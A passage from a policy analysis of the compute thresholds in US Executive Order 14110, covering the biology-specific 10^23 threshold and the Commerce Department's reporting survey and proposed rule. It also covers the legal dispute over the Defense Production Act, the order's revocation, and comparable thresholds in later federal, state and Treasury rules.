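Chen and colleagues have good evidence for the first assumption for protein language models. They trained models of between 1 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and the models' prediction errors fell along a smooth curve as compute rose. The curve also closely predicted the error of their 100-billion-parameter model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, at the same stage of training. The finished model beat the previous best results on 15 of 18 tests, but each equal improvement in test scores required multiplying the compute. On proteins unlike those in its training data, xTrimoPGLM-100B was less than 2% better than ESM2-15B on a standard measure of prediction, despite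 using nearly seven times the compute. This may be partly because its developers split its training between understanding proteins and generating them.

The relationship is weaker between tools of different kinds. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds made sense in biology. They noted that researchers had not firmly established how the performance of specialised tools scales with compute, and that data quality mattered much more for these tools than for general models. More recent evidence supports their doubts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) describes data as a critical bottleneck and reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks. In one benchmarking study from November 2025, general DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity. Epoch AI, whose work usually centres on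 training compute, concluded in a later survey of biology that compute was not the main constraint on biological models and might matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse.

The second assumption is harder to test, because few people have measured the danger of biological tools and some of the results are secret. Halstead thought most of the tools posed limited risks. He also thought they varied so much that compute was a less reliable guide to their risk than it is for language models.

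The most systematic attempt to rank AI biological tools by risk is the Global Risk Index, which RAND built with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. RAND's summary, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, reports that the index marked 13 of 57 state-of-the-art tools red, meaning high concern, and another 15 amber, meaning that they needed individual follow-up. The summary gives no compute figures, but only a handful of biological models are publicly known to have passed 10^23 operations, so most of the red tools were very probably below the threshold. This is the strongest evidence that the threshold was a poor way to identify the tools of most concern, though a red mark reflects what a tool might help someone do, not any known harm.

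### Other triggers, and the burden on laboratories

A trigger could instead depend on which biological data a model was trained on. Esvelt and colleagues, writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, suggested restricting access to certain datasets and adjusting training data to limit what a model can do in sensitive areas. A trigger based on data could be much narrower than the order's. Only about 2% of entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, come from viruses, and only some of those viruses cause disease. The order treated all the entries alike. Some developers already leave out certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences, as with Evo 2 and the openly released version of ESM3. But anyone who has an open model's weights can train it on the missing data, so a data trigger would also have to cover later training.

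Another option is to test what a model can do. Esvelt and colleagues proposed separate capability thresholds for different types of tool. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, argued for evaluating models before release, starting with any ability that could contribute to a pandemic. They preferred this to checking models against a list of named pathogens, because a list would be easier to follow but would miss new threats. Scientists had fully realised and validated only one of the paper's example abilities, so the tests would have been largely precautionary.

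Halstead explains that testing a biological design tool might produce dangerous knowledge that no one had before, and confirming the result could require hazardous laboratory work. A chatbot test, by contrast, usually checks whether the model can pass on dangerous knowledge that experts already have. He suggested that governments instead review the published literature regularly for signs of dangerous abilities in design tools, and keep the findings confidential. RAND is now building a continuously updated version of its index along similar lines. Reviewing the literature is safer than testing, but it works only after a developer has published something, and by then the model may be free to download.

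Developers know roughly how much compute a model will use before they train it, which is the best argument for keeping a low compute threshold despite its poor record as a measure of risk. Early notice matters because biologists have a strong tradition of sharing their models, and no one can recall a model once its weights are public. The government could also learn something about many smaller models from advance notice of even a few large ones, since about a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's later survey build on an existing model.

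The notice might not have contained much. Only 2.5% of the models in that survey had a documented risk assessment, and most of those assessments were for leading general-purpose language models. A laboratory that planned to publish a model's weights would also have had little to report about protecting them.

Moulange and colleagues worried about the burden on small developers. Academic and start-up laboratories build many of the tools and, unlike large technology companies, often lack the money and expertise for measures such as strong cybersecurity. There are also far more of them for a regulator to track. At 10^23, this was mostly a future concern, because so few models qualified. The order may have spared universities anyway, because it required only "companies" to report models. Read literally, that would also have exempted a non-profit such as the Arc Institute, which built the largest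 of these models.

To cover RoseTTAFold, Commerce would have had to lower the threshold to around 10^20 operations, which a laboratory could reach for a few thousand dollars in 2023. The rule would then have burdened a great deal of ordinary academic research, most of it harmless.

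## How Commerce applied the thresholds, and their end in January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that surveys defence-related industries, started collecting reports on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It sent a mandatory survey to companies it judged to be developing, or planning to develop, possible dual-use foundation models. Commerce said on social media that companies had to report "vital information", especially the results of safety tests. In July 2024, the Institute for Law & AI noted in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* that Commerce had published no further details of the requirements.

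The survey could miss any developer BIS did not already know about, and its answers would go out of date. For example, BIS would have learned about the Grok 3 training run from the survey only if xAI had received it and described its plans about ten months ahead.

### The proposed rule

On 9 September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent system to replace the survey, which it now called a pilot. It announced the plan in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), and the full text appeared two days later in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal.

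A developer would have had to email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for instance, would have covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer them. It would have had 14 days to complete any partial answer and seven to clarify an answer if asked. Once a developer had notified BIS, it could have stopped emailing only after confirming for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report.

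Each notice would have covered the next six months, so BIS would usually have known about a run before it began. But Fist estimated that 10^26 operations would take 40 days on a cluster at the reporting limit, so a company could have decided on a run just after one notice and finished it before the next.

The proposal settled some questions the order had left open about how to count operations. A multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, as in the usual formula. Chips often perform both in a single step, so without this rule a developer could have counted them as one and halved its total. BIS also defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. However, the duty applied to any "training run" above the threshold, and the text did not require developers to add up separate runs on the same model. A company whose pre-training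 and reinforcement learning each stayed below 10^26 operations could have argued that it had nothing to report, even if together they exceeded the threshold.

The duty to notify no longer depended on a model's size or on whether it was dangerous. BIS defined "company" to include universities and research centres, which removed the apparent exemption for non-profit developers. The definition also covered individuals and anyone located in the United States.

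For computing clusters, BIS kept the limit of 10^20 operations per second but raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, without giving a reason. This would have excluded clusters with slower connections, but the new text also dropped the order's condition that all the machines be in a single data centre.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The range is wide given that BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, though it may have kept the estimate vague to protect confidential answers. BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15, which is a small burden for companies spending tens of millions of dollars on a single training run.

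### The missing biology survey

The proposed regulation had no 10^23 threshold. BIS wrote that "a separate survey" would deal with models trained primarily on biological sequence data, but it is unclear whether BIS ever issued one.

If it did not, the January 2024 survey was probably its only means of applying the biology threshold. That survey went to companies associated with dual-use foundation models, a category that most biological models do not fit well. ESM3 came out in June 2024, and the government may never have received a report on it unless BIS had sent the January survey to the model's developer, EvolutionaryScale, or contacted the company later.

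Some biosecurity specialists still wanted to use the 10^23 threshold. In December 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024) advised the government's AI Safety Institute to scrutinise biological models trained with more than 10^23 operations. It also recommended scrutinising models whose developers claimed worrying capabilities and models trained on highly sensitive biological data, however little compute they used. The center regarded 10^23 as the current frontier and wanted officials to revise the figure regularly.

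### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents several powers over industry. Title I lets the government require companies to fill its contracts first, and Title III lets it pay to expand production. Commerce relied on section 705, in Title VII, which lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

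Republicans objected within weeks. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the act inconsistent because he had not used it to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Senator Mike Rounds said there was no national emergency on AI, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). In February 2024, the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the act allowed the government to promote production, not to regulate a new technology.

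Nancy Mace, a Republican congresswoman, endorsed that letter the following month when she chaired the hearing transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). She called the use of the act "quite frankly, illegal" and cited a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the collected information could become a target list for foreign hackers. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, praised the order for balancing innovation with equity, but his opening statement did not address the legal objection.

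At the same hearing, Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, set out the legal case in more detail in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024). He argued that the act was meant to increase defence production in emergencies, but that Biden was using it to demand confidential documents indefinitely from companies that might have no government contracts. He added that the order identified no emergency or shortage for the reports to address. If the country needed a new system for regulating AI, he said, Congress had to create it.

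BIS said in the proposed rule that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need more capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know, BIS argued, which companies could build such models, how reliable the models were and whether attackers could steal or disable them. It also had to prepare the defence industry for hostile groups using the same technology. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, presented the reports as an extension of the bureau's long-standing surveys of the defence industry.

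The Institute for Law & AI called the main objections "legally dubious". Section 705 supports that view, at least on production and emergencies. It lets the president collect whatever information is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act, and it expressly covers studies of industry's ability to support national defence. The passages that BIS quoted do not require an emergency. Chilson's objection that the order never linked the reports to the defence industry was stronger. BIS supplied that link six months after his testimony, but a court might have asked whether defence was the real purpose, since the order and Commerce's own announcement had stressed safety so much.

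The objection to a reporting duty with no end date was also stronger. Earlier surveys under section 705 had each recorded the state of an industry at a single point in time, and BIS had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had said that using the power in peacetime to collect industrial data would intrude on business owners. His remark was not binding, but it supports the view that requiring quarterly reports indefinitely was unusual. An article in Lawfare argued that using Title VII to govern frontier models went against the marginal role Congress had intended for it.

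Nobody had challenged the duty in court by July 2024. In public comments on the proposed rule that autumn, Encode Justice supported it, and the Future of Life Institute (2024) wanted BIS to go further by creating a registry of large groups of AI chips. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule, calling it burdensome and a threat to companies' confidential information.

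### Revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation was in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which revoked many Biden-era orders, according to legal notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which required officials to review the actions agencies had taken under Biden's order.

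The title of the second order gives the main reason for the change. Trump later explained it more fully in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), taking credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers. He objected to regulating AI companies in general, and would have done so whatever thresholds Biden had chosen.

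BIS had not finalized its proposed rule when Trump revoked the order. It is unclear what became of the answers to the January 2024 survey. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence, and that protection did not depend on Biden's order.

The power to demand reports did not end with the thresholds. A later president could use section 705 of the Defense Production Act again as long as Congress keeps the act in force. In 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, threatened to use the act in a dispute over AI safety guardrails. Lawfare judged that his threat probably relied on Title I, which has much stronger powers of compulsion than the section Biden used.

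### Voluntary testing in place of reports

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept some of the biosecurity aims of Biden's order but had no threshold for reporting biological models. Its main biosecurity measure would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screened orders and verified customers, and the government would enforce the requirement. Biden's order had a similar funding condition.

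According to *Five Things*, from the newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026), Trump had revoked the earlier screening framework by June 2026 but had not published a replacement. Screening was therefore still voluntary, and the heads of four leading AI companies had asked Congress to make it mandatory.

For AI models, the plan relied on tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute. CAISI would work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including biological ones. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that a very small number of biological models deserved the same attention, because their training data might give them more worrying biological abilities than larger general-purpose models had. It suggested that CAISI choose these models by their data, range of uses, compute and several other features,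 whereas in December 2024 the Johns Hopkins center had treated crossing 10^23 operations as enough reason for scrutiny.

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump introduced a federal category of "covered frontier model" that did not depend on training compute. He gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model had to be to qualify. The director of the National Security Agency would make that decision after consulting other officials. Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) reported that a draft in May had allowed for review up to 90 days before public release.

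Capability tests can cover small but dangerous models, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of the 10^26 threshold. But a developer cannot tell from its training plans whether a model will be covered, and it may have to ask the government because the tests are classified. The order also does not cover biological capabilities, so a biological model, however dangerous, would not qualify unless it also had advanced cyber abilities.

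The order explicitly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval requirement. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's wider actions since April 2026 amount to a licensing regime anyway.

### Thresholds in other laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both laws on frontier models, use a threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 became law in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. Neither law has a lower threshold for biological models, and Evo 2, the largest such model in early 2025, used about one forty-fourth of 10^26 operations. The European Union's threshold is 10^25, and it has no separate threshold for biology either.

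Congress could still override the state laws. A bipartisan draft bill released in June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

One federal rule does have a biology threshold. The Treasury Department restricts American investment in Chinese technology under rules that took effect on 2 January 2025, less than three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's AI order. The rules are based on a separate Biden order, so the revocation did not affect them. According to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Final China Outbound Investment Rule*, Americans may not make covered investments related to AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is primarily biological sequences. They must notify Treasury within 30 days of covered investments related to any other AI system above 10^23.

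Treasury's biology threshold is ten times lower than its general one, compared with a thousand times lower in Biden's AI order. A Chinese biology model trained with as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B (6 × 10^23 operations) would fall below the threshold for the investment ban but above the one for notification. One trained with as much as Evo 2 would exceed both. The notification threshold applies to every kind of AI, so it would also cover a language model on the scale of GPT-3. According to LexBlog, this threshold was the lowest that Treasury had proposed.

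Congress wrote the investment programme into law in a defence bill that Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Arnold & Porter's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime* (2025) still lists the 10^23 notification limit. The new law left Treasury's existing rules in place for now but called for revised ones by March 2027, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).
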